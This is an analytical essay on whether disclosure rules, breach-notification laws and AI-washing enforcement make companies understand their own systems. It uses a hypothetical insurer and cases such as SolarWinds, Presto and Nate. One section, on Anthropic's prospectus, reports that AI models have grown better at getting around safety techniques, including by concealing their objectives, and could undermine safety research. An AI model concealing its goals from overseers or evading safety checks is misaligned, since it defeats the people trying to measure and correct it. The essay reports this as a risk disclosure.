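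The incidents that companies disclosed to investors support the chairman's view that existing rules catch what matters financially. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges when it wound down a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. Most of the other disclosed cases involved lawsuits or investigations. The database also contained 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content at these companies and 57 errors by their generative AI, the category Fenmoor's chatbot would fall into, but none of these appeared in a filing.

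The severity of harm to the public was a poor predictor of whether companies disclosed an incident. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 incidents that the researchers rated as severe and 4 of the 215 rated as limited. The sample is too small to establish whether severity makes a difference. Even if companies were three times as likely to disclose severe incidents as limited ones, a study of this size would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time.

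The result is weak evidence of ignorance, because most of these companies must have known about the incidents. Newspapers had covered them, and journalists usually ask a company for comment. A company that leaves a well-publicized failure out of its 10-K is making a judgment about materiality or legal risk. The study is therefore good evidence that a company's filings can omit things it knows.

The database is missing the failures that would best test a company's understanding, because reporters can't write about, for example, a biased hiring screen if nobody has noticed the bias. Chincholikar and Chawla say they cannot tell whether these omissions bias their estimate upward or downward.

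The UK evidence supports the same conclusion. Gemini labeled passages in only seven of the 9,821 reports as describing actual harm from AI. Jaworski and Sutton read those passages and found that only four reports described a real incident. They consider it almost certain that the small number reflects where companies report incidents, not how often incidents happen.

### What the counts leave out about inventories

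An inventory is the first of the four conditions for understanding, and none of these studies measures one. The nearest evidence is what companies say about their suppliers. In the UK, 19 percent of the 2025 reports mentioned an outside AI provider, most often Microsoft. Companies may have left out other providers because they thought them unimportant, or because nobody had told the people writing the report. In 65 reports, the company indicated that it relied on an outside provider but didn't name it, though it may have known the name and preferred to keep it private.

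Asking companies directly would be better, but their answers can mislead. Fenmoor's technology chief could truthfully say in a survey that the company keeps a list of its AI systems, even though the list omits the hiring screen. Questions about unapproved tools can also mislead, because a company that has searched its network will report more unapproved use than one that has never looked, and will appear to have less control despite knowing more. A useful survey would ask how the company compiled its list and when somebody last checked it.

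### Anthropic's prospectus

The incident study excluded 243 incidents because the companies involved were private. Anthropic, a large private AI developer at the time, has since had to describe its risks to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contains the prospectus that a company must publish before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 each on November 18 and sold about 956 million itself, raising roughly $79 billion before costs.

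The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to the Associated Press, while those of its rival SpaceX took up 38 of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Length alone doesn't show how well a company knows its AI, since the second-longest section in the same comparison, at about 50,400 words, came from the quantum computing company Quantinuum.

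The content of the disclosures is more revealing, but it varies in quality. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the warning that drew the most attention, that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning names no mechanism, and any other developer of advanced AI could copy it. It would not rate as substantive on the UK scale.

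Other passages would come much closer. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. Misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could undermine that research or introduce flaws into future models. Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the cost of a catastrophic incident.

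These passages explain how a failure would happen and which of the company's own safeguards it would weaken. The closest Fenmoor comes is admitting that it cannot detect every misuse of unapproved tools. The software that Hope and colleagues used would largely miss the value of these passages, because they contain hardly any names, dates or amounts.

Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. After a close reading, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misaligned models mostly as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it says little about the risks to anyone other than investors and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public.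 That gap follows from the materiality test, which Anthropic's lawyers had to apply, as any company's would.

### Whether the duty or the testing came first

Anthropic's leaders were already talking about its main worries while the company was private and had no 10-K to file, so it did not discover them by writing a prospectus. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, more than six weeks before the filing, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent.

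These are opinions about the future of a technology, which a person can hold without having examined any particular system. The sentence about concealment is closer to the kind of knowledge that the four checks test for. A claim that models have become *better* at getting around safety techniques requires someone to have compared newer models with older ones. A developer has its own reasons to do this, since it needs the results to train its next model and to decide what it can safely sell. The sentence therefore most likely came from Anthropic's testing. But this is an inference from the wording, and a lawyer could have based a similar sentence on published research about AI models in general.

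The duty to disclose probably affected how much of this knowledge Anthropic put in writing. The law is harsher on share offerings than on annual reports. The statutory safe harbor for forecasts does not cover a company's first public offering, although a separate judicial doctrine protects forecasts accompanied by careful warnings. Investors who buy shares in the offering can generally sue over a material misstatement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue over the omission of a required fact, which *Macquarie* rules out under the main antifraud rule. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by leaving out a known danger than by describing it.

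In an offering, the banks that sell the shares also have to investigate the company. They can be liable for errors in the prospectus, and their main defense is to show that they investigated reasonably, so their lawyers question managers and ask for documents. If Anthropic learned anything about its own systems from the offering, it was probably when an outsider asked for the evidence behind a statement in the prospectus. No such outsider takes part in an ordinary 10-K. Had Fenmoor gone public this year, its banks would certainly have asked about the claims model, because claims are an insurer's largest cost. They would have had much less reason to ask about a screen that helps choose 600 new employees a year.

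SpaceX and Anthropic both faced these rules in 2026 and produced very different risk sections, most obviously because they are different businesses. The comparison also suggests that the duty to disclose does not alone determine how much a company says about AI. A company that already studies how its models fail has findings to disclose, while one that doesn't can satisfy its lawyers with a general warning.

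Anthropic will have to file its first 10-K in early 2027, and banks won't question its managers for that filing. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies reuse much of the text in their risk disclosures from one year to the next. Anthropic's models change faster than such text does, so a reader could check whether the passage on concealment has changed with them.

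## Whether cybersecurity disclosure rules changed what firms do

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule is the closest precedent for an AI item in the 10-K. Researchers have observed some of what companies did about security, such as which software they ran and whom they tried to hire, but most of this evidence concerns state laws that make companies notify people whose data has been stolen. Almost all the evidence on the SEC rule comes from the text companies published in its first year.

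### What each step asked a company to know

Under the 2011 staff guidance, a company with a costly breach might have to mention it in its risk factors, discussion of results, account of legal proceedings or financial statements, but the guidance did not require companies to look for breaches. The 2018 guidance dealt more with how companies respond internally after finding one. It stressed cybersecurity policies and procedures, and it advised companies to consider stopping insiders from trading between an incident and its disclosure.

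By 2023 the SEC had found that companies still varied in how much they disclosed about the cause, scope and impact of incidents. Item 1C now requires a company to describe its processes, "if any", for assessing, identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks, along with management's role and the board's oversight. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires it to describe the nature, scope, timing and impact of each material incident. After discovering an incident, the company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. The Attorney General can postpone a filing to protect national security or public safety.

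AT&T's 2024 filings, printed side by side in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026), show how the sections differ. In February, AT&T warned in its risk factors that cyberattacks might harm its operations. It explained in Item 1C that its audit committee oversaw data security and that a chief information security officer led a large team. In July, it reported in a Form 8-K that attackers had copied records of customers' calls and texts from a cloud platform in April. Only the 8-K disclosed a particular failure, and AT&T filed it almost three months after hearing of the theft because the Justice Department had twice approved a delay.

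| Step | What it asked for | What a company needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 staff guidance | Cyber risks and incidents that existing rules already covered | Which known incidents were material |
| 2018 Commission guidance | The same, with more attention to internal procedures | Who hears about an incident, and when |
| Item 1C (2023) | Processes, managers' roles, board oversight, material effects | Its own procedures and who is responsible for them |
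| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (2023) | Each material incident | That the incident happened, and how much it mattered |

None of these steps requires a company to inventory or test its computer systems. The SEC also weakened the rule between proposal and adoption by dropping a requirement that companies consider whether incidents too small to matter individually were material together. A similar requirement would be important for AI systems like Fenmoor's chatbot, which makes many small mistakes but no large one.

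### The first Item 1C sections

Haapamäki and Sihvonen collected the Item 1C sections of 10-Ks filed in 2024. After removing shell companies, funds, very small businesses and companies with missing financial data, they had 3,440. They measured each section in three ways:

- Length: the average section had 739 words, and the middle half ran from 516 to 925.
- Bloat: a language model summarized each section, and the researchers calculated what proportion of the original length the summary saved. The average was 59 percent, so a typical section could shrink to about 300 words.
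- Specificity: software counted names, dates, numbers and similar details, much as Hope and colleagues had done for risk factors. It found about five per hundred words, roughly the same low rate.

The low specificity is a little surprising because Item 1C mostly requires facts a company can look up, such as who runs security and whom that person reports to, whereas risk factors describe things that may never happen.

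Larger and more profitable companies wrote longer and more specific sections, as did companies whose boards had a risk committee. Companies also tended to match the length and detail of their closest competitors' sections. Companies whose previous 10-K used more legal vocabulary wrote shorter and vaguer sections. Haapamäki and Sihvonen attribute this to fear of litigation, although vocabulary is a rough measure of legal risk. Together, the characteristics they examined explained less than a fifth of the variation between companies.

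The most important result for this subject is that companies with past trouble did not write significantly longer, more padded or more specific sections than other companies. This was true both of the roughly 16 percent that had previously disclosed a cyberattack and of the 6 percent that had reported weaknesses in their IT controls. The sample is large enough to make the result fairly precise, and the estimates imply that a past attack added at most about 5 percent to a section's length, or some 40 words.

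A company that has been attacked ought to know more about its own security than one that has not. Earlier studies found that breached companies disclosed more than others when disclosure was voluntary. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the rule removed this difference by setting a minimum for everybody. They also cite a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, which found that before the 2011 guidance, the few companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to suffer an incident later. After the guidance, far more companies disclosed such risks and the link weakened. Pressure to disclose apparently made the warnings less useful for telling companies apart.

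Companies wrote new text for the new section, Item 1C, rather than simply moving old text into it. The typical company added 29 sentences there and kept about as many cybersecurity sentences in its risk factors as before. Haapamäki and Sihvonen trained software to sort cybersecurity sentences into eight topics based on the rule. About three-quarters of those in the risk factors described threats, mostly in generic terms, and that share hardly changed from 2022 to 2024. In Item 1C, 43 percent of the sentences covered processes for handling risk, 20 percent board oversight and 13 percent management's role.

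The text was therefore new to readers, but the companies may already have known what it said. AT&T, for example, would have known without the rule that it had a chief information security officer. The study cannot distinguish companies that wrote down a procedure they had followed for years from those that created one to have something to describe.

Investors hardly reacted to the disclosures. In a sample of 1,204 filings, neither the length nor the specificity of Item 1C was significantly related to share price movements or trading volume around the filing date. Analysts did not ask significantly more about cybersecurity on earnings calls after the rule took effect. Investors also showed no special interest in amended 10-Ks that added a missing Item 1C, but only 11 companies filed one, so that test could have detected only a very large effect. One explanation is that companies had already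 reported anything important on Form 8-K.

Investors may care more about how much a company spends on security than about which committees oversee it. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* links disclosing security spending to a lower cost of debt and equity, using SEC comment letters as the outside pressure that led companies to disclose. Item 1C does not require companies to report this spending. If investors ignore Item 1C disclosures, any effect on what companies do must come from preparing them or from fear of the SEC and the courts.

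### What practitioners and banks say about it

Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed four practitioners: the chief research officer of a listed cybersecurity company, a board member of another, the chief executive of a cybersecurity industry association, and a chief financial officer who serves on an audit committee. Each read some representative Item 1C sections. The practitioners thought companies had written these sections to comply with the rule and had revealed little about how their security worked. They attributed the lack of detail to fear of lawsuits and the sensitivity of the information. They thought the rule was mainly useful inside companies, because it formalizes documentation and helps boards hold people to account.

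The interviews with four practitioners are the most direct support for the self-examination argument in the research on Item 1C, but they are limited evidence. Three of the four work in the cybersecurity industry, which benefits when companies take security more seriously. The interviews were meant to help the researchers plan their statistical work, and the rest of the study uses no internal records. Aalto University's press release about the study, *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity*, nevertheless presents as a finding that the rule has made cyber risks more visible to senior managers, which four interviews cannot establish for thousands of companies.

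Some opponents of the rule also believe it changed what companies do. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five trade associations for banks and securities firms asked the SEC to rescind both Item 106, the basis for Item 1C, and Item 1.05. They complained that companies now describe similar security frameworks, reporting lines and committees. They suggested that this may be partly because companies adopted internal processes to suit the rule and copied those that competitors described. They also argued that the disclosures take staff away from defending systems and help attackers, who can look up which officer to impersonate.

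The associations want the rule gone, so they have a reason to exaggerate its influence, and they offer no examples. Banks are also unusual because their supervisors already examine their security in private. Still, practitioners who value the rule and lobbyists who oppose it agree that it led firms to adopt procedures, but disagree about whether the procedures are any good. A company that copies a competitor's incident plan does have a plan, but it may not fit the company's own systems.

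The SEC may soon make it possible to test whether its rules changed what companies do. Atkins has signaled skepticism about Item 1.05, and Covington, in *Preparing for the 2026 reporting season in an evolving regulatory landscape* (2025), expected the SEC's staff to pay less attention to it. If the Commission rescinds Item 106, researchers could check whether companies keep the committees and procedures they described in Item 1C. Companies that valued these would have little reason to drop them.

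### What companies did under state breach laws

California passed the first state breach notification law in 2002, and every state had one by 2018. These laws generally require a company that discovers unauthorized access to people's personal data to notify those people. California's legislators hoped that fear of embarrassment would make companies protect data better.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, tested whether breach disclosure laws changed what companies did by measuring the age of the web server software at 213,810 US companies. A web server is the program that delivers a website's pages, and it usually sends its name and version number with each page. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, has stored this information for decades. Unlike a 10-K, these version numbers are evidence of what a company did,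 and companies that ran old software were more likely to suffer a successful hack.

After the California law, companies headquartered there ran server software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of about ten days on average. Larger companies responded more, but Murciano-Goroff calls the overall effect modest. The estimate may be somewhat low because companies elsewhere also had to comply if they had customers in California.

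Companies responded more clearly where a law rewarded a particular step. Many state laws do not require companies to notify anyone about stolen data if it was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study in which Miller and Tucker found that hospitals in states with breach laws encrypted more of their data. But Miller and Tucker also found that encryption did not reduce publicized data losses overall, and speculated that it made hospitals less careful about controlling access.

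In *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, Ashraf and Sunder (2023) report that after states passed these laws, companies were more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity and to have a cybersecurity officer. Their cost of equity, the return investors require for holding the shares, fell on average. The drop was smaller for companies that had acted on cyber risk before the laws, as one would expect if the laws worked by getting companies to act. The researchers conclude that regulators can use disclosure requirements to make managers reduce risk.

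*Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading*, a 2021 conference paper on listed companies from 2000 to 2017, finds that investment in cybersecurity rose significantly only in states with stricter disclosure laws. It scores each state's law on four features: enforcement by the state's attorney general, an explicit deadline, explicit penalties, and detailed requirements for the notice. Companies that did not increase their investment suffered more breaches afterwards, and their executives avoided larger losses by selling shares before the price fell.

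The researchers in this study identified investment by searching companies' filings and press releases for keywords, so they would miss a company that quietly improved its security but count one that announced a small project. The comparison also cannot show that the lack of investment caused the breaches, since badly run companies may be more likely both to neglect security and to suffer breaches.

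### When it pays not to look

Breach laws apply only after a company discovers a breach, which gives it a reason not to look for one. The conference paper cites an older version of this problem from economic theory. If sellers who test a product must disclose bad results, some will choose not to test.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody steals data from Fenmoor. If Fenmoor monitors its network, it always finds the theft and pays $6 million to notify customers and settle their claims. If it does not monitor, it finds out only when an outsider exposes the theft, which happens 30 percent of the time. It then pays $12 million because the scandal is worse.

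| | Monitoring | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient law | 0.10 × $6m = $600,000 | 0.10 × 0.30 × $12m = $360,000 |
| Strict law, which raises the cost of an exposed theft to $30m | 0.10 × $6m = $600,000 | 0.10 × 0.30 × $30m = $900,000 |

Under the lenient law, Fenmoor would save money by not monitoring, even if monitoring were free. Under the strict law, monitoring saves money if it costs less than $300,000 a year. The example leaves out that monitoring could also let Fenmoor stop a theft before it gets worse. It also gives only one possible explanation for why investment rose where the laws were strict. A stricter law might instead have attracted more attention from executives.

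Embarrassment alone may not be enough to change what firms do. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) tracks revenue at 302 stores of a US retailer over 20 weeks around its disclosure of a data breach. Revenue did not fall, either overall or in any group of stores. The study covers only one retailer, whose customers may have been unusually loyal or had nowhere else to shop. But if customers often ignore such notices, most of the pressure on firms must come from penalties and lawsuits.

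Actual breaches seem to prompt a more substantial response. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021) matched breaches with job advertisements and found that companies advertised for significantly more cybersecurity staff in the quarters after a breach. Most of the jobs involved managing security strategy or identifying and analyzing threats. Companies also advertised for public relations staff, and did so sooner. Job advertisements are evidence of what a company intended, but they do not show whether it filled the posts.

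No study measures firms' responses to breaches and to disclosure laws on the same scale, so nobody can say exactly how much more firms change after a breach than after a law. The two effects also overlap, because researchers usually know about a breach only because a law made the company report it. But a company that has just had a breach knows what went wrong and can hire people to fix it, while one that only might have to report a breach must first work out how it could fail.

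### Discovery dates that came late

Breach laws with deadlines also give companies a reason to misstate when they discovered a breach. Some states require a company to notify people within a fixed number of days after discovery, and outsiders usually have only the company's word for the date. Under a 45-day limit, a company that finds a breach on March 1 must notify people by April 15. If it claims to have found the breach on March 11, it gains ten more days to repair its systems and prepare its explanation.

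Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, looked for signs of this in executives' share trading. They studied 250 material incidents from 2010 to 2021 for which the company had given a discovery date. Insider sales rose sharply in the ten days before that date and then returned to normal. In about 24 percent of the incidents, there were unusual sales before the reported discovery. These sales averaged about $1 million, and the sellers avoided a loss of 4.8 percent over the next 180 days. Similar companies that had never had an incident showed no such pattern.

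Lin and She infer that managers at some of these companies already knew about the breach. The pattern was more common for severe incidents and where a deadline applied, and less common at companies with strong internal controls or a high risk of litigation. Companies with this pattern also tended to file near the end of the permitted period. Nobody can observe the true discovery date, so for any single company the trades might be a coincidence, or an executive might have heard a rumor that the security staff had yet to confirm.

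The SEC's deadline for disclosing a cybersecurity incident starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, so a company can gain time by deciding later, without misstating a date. The rule requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay, which limits this, but they still make the decision themselves. In the rule's first months, some companies instead filed under Item 1.05, which is for material incidents, before they had decided whether an incident was material. In May 2024, the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance asked them to report such incidents under a different item so that investors could tell which ones were material.

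Other companies may never report an attack. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month when a company discovered an attack that it disclosed, compared with 3.6 percent for withheld attacks. Companies thus tended to withhold the most damaging attacks.

These results suggest that people inside some companies knew of breaches that the official disclosures reported late or left out. They offer little evidence about whether companies learned anything from having to disclose, but they mean that an incident rule can improve what investors know only if someone can check the company's account.

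### SEC cases over minimized breaches

The SEC's enforcement cases come closer to showing what companies knew, because the agency can demand internal records. Many recent cases stem from the hacking of SolarWinds, which made Orion, network management software that thousands of organizations used. Attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and the breach became public in December 2020. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four companies that the attackers had reached through the software or in related attacks. None admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

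| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyber risks were hypothetical | Two intrusions had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | The attacker had read a limited number of emails | The attacker had also reached at least 145 files in cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | General warnings about intrusions | The attacker had been in its network | $995,000 |
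| Mimecast | An account of the attack | Its account left out what code the attacker took and how many encrypted credentials it accessed | $990,000 |

These companies' disclosures were vague or incomplete even though their security staff had investigated and found more than the companies published. The SEC also found that Unisys had inadequate disclosure controls. Peirce and Uyeda dissented, arguing that the SEC was second-guessing the companies in hindsight and treating immaterial details as material.

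In an earlier case, by contrast, staff had the necessary knowledge but it did not reach the executives who decided what to publish. In January 2019 security staff at First American, a real estate title insurer, found a flaw that exposed customers' documents on the internet, and they failed to fix it on time. In May a journalist told the company about the flaw, and First American made public statements about it. Nobody had told the senior executives responsible for those statements that staff had known for months. In 2021 the company paid nearly $500,000 to settle a charge over its disclosure controls. This resembles Fenmoor, where the claims department wrote "hail" on a form and the finance department recorded a storm loss.

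The SEC had less success against SolarWinds itself. In October 2023 it sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's security and understated risks they knew about. The complaint quoted internal documents, including an engineer's warning that the company's remote access system was "not very secure". In July 2024 federal judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He found the company's general risk warnings adequate. He also rejected the claim about disclosure controls, because the company had a system for classifying incidents and misjudging two of them did not make the system deficient. He let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website, but the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

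The ruling on risk warnings shows that a broadly worded risk factor can still be enough, even when a company's engineers have put their doubts in writing. The surviving claim concerned factual statements about the company's current security practices, the kind that Item 1C now requires every year. But the case may also have taught companies to keep fewer records. Security officers warned the court in a brief that using internal criticism as evidence would discourage staff from writing it down. Fenmoor's lawyers might draw the same lesson and delete the empty test column from their spreadsheet.

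### What carries over to AI

The easiest part of the cyber rule to copy is Item 1C. An AI version would ask Fenmoor to describe its processes, if any, for managing AI risks and to explain who is responsible. If the practitioners and the banks are right, Fenmoor would write down its procedures, perhaps adopt new ones, and probably name a manager and a board committee for AI. That would help with assigned monitoring, one of the four conditions for understanding. The effect could be larger than it was for cybersecurity, since Haapamäki and Sihvonen found the biggest changes in disclosure at companies that had previously written least about the subject. But the disclosures could also have less substance, because by 2023 many companies already had security chiefs, incident plans and published frameworks to follow, and fewer have anything comparable for AI.

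Item 1.05 would be much harder to adapt to AI. The cyber rule defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardizes a company's information systems or the data in them, but Fenmoor had fully authorized the claims model that underestimated the hail damage. Suppose the $38 million came from 9,500 claims, each estimated about $4,000 too low. An error of that size may be normal, and no single estimate would be worth reporting. Someone would have to compare thousands of estimates with repair bills to see the failure. Even for cybersecurity, SIFMA complains that nobody can tell what counts as a "series of related" occurrences. Every AI system makes some errors, so a rule would also have to specify how many amount to an incident, or leave that to the company. Strauss and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by defining an AI incident by its effect on the business, but the company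 still has to trace that effect back to the AI.

Cyberattacks are also easier to discover than problems in a hiring screen, because criminals demand ransoms, stolen records turn up for sale, and police or journalists may call. Breach laws work largely because outsiders may expose a company that has not looked. Outsiders are very unlikely to expose a problem in the hiring screen. If Fenmoor had the same 10 percent chance of a problem and the same $600,000 expected cost of finding it, but outsiders exposed only 1 percent of hidden problems, looking would save Fenmoor money only if exposure cost more than $600 million (0.10 × 0.01 × $600 million = $600,000). No disclosure rule is likely to carry a penalty that large, so for this kind of system a duty to report what a company discovers would have little effect without a separate duty to test.

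Companies also have less excuse for secrecy about AI than about cybersecurity. Haapamäki and Sihvonen argue that a vague Item 1C may be good security, because detail about defenses helps attackers. Most AI failures involve no attacker, and telling investors that a hiring screen ranks older applicants lower does not make it do so more often. Disclosure can sometimes help people exploit a system. Fraudsters could use a detailed account of an insurer's claims model to inflate their claims, and people can manipulate a chatbot if they know its weaknesses. But for most systems security cannot explain vague text, so the remaining explanations are fear of lawsuits, concern about competitors, or ignorance. A vague AI section is therefore slightly stronger evidence of ignorance than a vague cybersecurity section, although companies often know much more than they publish, as in the SolarWinds cases.

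## Whether penalties for exaggerated AI claims make firms check their systems

Companies seldom face legal action for vague warnings about AI, but several have faced it for what regulators call AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. Fear of such action might lead a company to test a system before promoting it, which would partly fill a gap left by the disclosure rules. It might also lead the company to stop promoting the system.

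Cases over exaggerated AI claims, like the SEC's cybersecurity cases, draw on companies' internal records. But the published orders and complaints contain only the agency's account, and companies that settle usually neither admit nor deny it.

### What a company needs to defend a claim

The SEC brings these cases under the general rules on fraud and misleading statements. According to Mayer Brown, the SEC is concerned about overstated capabilities, wrong accounts of how a company uses AI, and unsupported statements about performance, automation or governance. The laws differ on whether a company can defend itself by saying it did not know a claim was false.

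- Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. Private shareholders rely on this rule too.
- Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act covers false statements that bring in money from selling securities. The SEC only has to prove negligence, a lack of reasonable care.
- The Marketing Rule covers investment advisers' advertisements. An adviser may not state a material fact unless it reasonably expects to be able to substantiate it if the SEC asks.
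- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, treats a factual advertising claim as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it.

Suppose Fenmoor tells investors that its claims model estimates repair costs to within 5 percent, but nobody has compared the estimates with the bills. If the figure is wrong, shareholders suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to show more than carelessness. The SEC could win under Section 17(a)(2) by showing that a careful company would have checked, provided Fenmoor was selling securities at the time. The rules for advisers and advertisers are stricter, since making a claim without evidence can break them even if the claim turns out to be true. But neither covers what an insurer tells its shareholders.

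To be safe under all four, Fenmoor would need a dated comparison of the current model version's estimates with final repair bills, covering enough claims. An auditor checking whether Fenmoor had assessed how the model can fail would ask for much the same file.

### Two investment advisers

The SEC (2024) announced its first AI washing settlements in March 2024. One was with Delphia, a Toronto firm whose software managed small investors' portfolios. Delphia claimed that its AI learned from clients' own data to predict which companies were about to succeed. The firm had collected some of this data but never used it in its investment algorithms.

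In July 2021, answering questions from SEC examiners, Delphia admitted that it had not used clients' data and had no algorithm that could. It corrected its official brochure the next month, promised to review its other material, created a compliance manager's post and hired two compliance consultants. Yet it kept claiming otherwise in press releases, emails and social media posts until August 2023. According to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024), the SEC blamed an unclear approval process, in which the employees and consultants who handled advertising could not tell who was responsible for what. Testing would not have helped, because Delphia already knew the claim was false but failed to get that information to the people writing its emails.

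The other settlement was with Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm that advertised "expert AI driven forecasts" its technology did not include. The firm could not produce documents to support its claim to be the first regulated AI financial adviser. According to Davis Polk (2024), it also had none for its claim that its forecasts beat the International Monetary Fund's by 34 percent. The SEC did not need to find out whether the firm had never checked that figure or had checked it and thrown away the work. It also did not decide whether either firm's technology would have counted as AI, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First-Ever Enforcement Actions for “AI Washing”* (2024).

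Delphia made its admission during an SEC examination, in which staff inspect a registered adviser and can ask how a product works. In late 2023 the SEC also sent questions about AI to a number of advisers. Listed companies such as Fenmoor receive only comment letters and do not face routine examinations of this kind.

### Presto's drive-thru orders

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, was listed on Nasdaq and filed reports with the SEC, so its case is more informative about companies like Fenmoor. It sold Presto Voice, which takes orders at drive-thru restaurants. The SEC settled with the company in January 2025 and published its findings in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

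From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech recognition from a supplier, Hi Auto, while Presto called it "our technology" in its filings. Presto then began installing units with its own software, and in five registration statements it claimed that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. In the first version of that software, workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70 percent of orders.

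Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent, counting only interventions by restaurant staff. If a restaurant's staff stepped in on four of 100 orders and workers abroad typed in all 100, Presto's rate would be 96 percent. Investors would think the software had handled 96 orders by itself, when it had handled none.

Presto's executives knew this about their own software. In January 2023 one objected that Presto was promoting its accuracy to investors when the "AI is doing NONE of the work", and several other senior executives raised similar concerns. They knew much less about Hi Auto's. The SEC found in a footnote that Presto did not understand in detail what Hi Auto's technology could do or how much human help it needed, and so had no adequate basis for claiming that those units eliminated human order taking. Presto had also published Hi Auto's performance figures without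 verifying them. Of the SEC findings described here, this one comes closest to faulting a listed company for not understanding an AI system. Fenmoor would face the same risk if it repeated its chatbot supplier's accuracy figures to investors.

The SEC found that Presto had made misleading statements while selling securities, filed misleading reports, and broken the rule on disclosure controls. Either of the first two findings would have supported an order without the third. From September 2022 to December 2024, Presto had no established process for drafting, reviewing or approving its periodic reports, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. The executives who objected to the 95 percent figure were right, but no procedure required anybody to act on their objections. The SEC did not have to decide whether a company with a proper review process but no tests of its AI would also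 break the controls rule.

Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the investigation, and it took three attempts. In October 2023 it named Hi Auto and admitted using human agents. In November it wrote that over 70 percent of orders needed them. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that at most of the others every order needed them. The investigation led Presto to publish these facts, but people inside the company had known the most important one for nearly two years.

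### The founder of Nate

Nate was a private startup, so it filed no annual reports, but the fraud rules also apply to private companies that sell shares. Its shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. The SEC (2025) sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, in April 2025, alleging that he raised over $42 million by lying about the app's use of AI. When an investor asked how often a person had to step in, he allegedly answered that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time. Contract workers were entering virtually all the orders, and in June 2021 an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

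According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Nate tracked its system's automation rates on a dashboard, but Saniger restricted access to it and described the figures as a trade secret. The SEC alleges that he also told engineers not to report on the AI's progress to other employees. If this is true, the company understood its product less because he wanted to keep up an exaggerated claim, since most of the staff could no longer find out how it worked.

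These are allegations, and Saniger pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The lawsuit and the criminal case were the first over AI washing under the second Trump administration (Leiva, 2025), so enforcement did not end with the Gensler SEC. But the cases came too late for Nate's investors, because the company had closed in January 2023, after a news article raised doubts about its technology in June 2022.

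### The FTC's cases and subpoenas

The FTC polices what companies tell customers, and its AI cases more often involve claims that nobody had tested. DoNotPay sold an online service that it called the world's first robot lawyer. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for the claim. Workado advertised a tool as 98 percent accurate at detecting text written by AI, but in independent testing it was right about 53 percent of the time on general text.

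Workado had to agree to stop making claims about its system's accuracy unless it had reliable evidence, and to keep that evidence. Under an order like this, a company must check its system if it wants to keep making those claims, but it can also comply by dropping them and never running a test.

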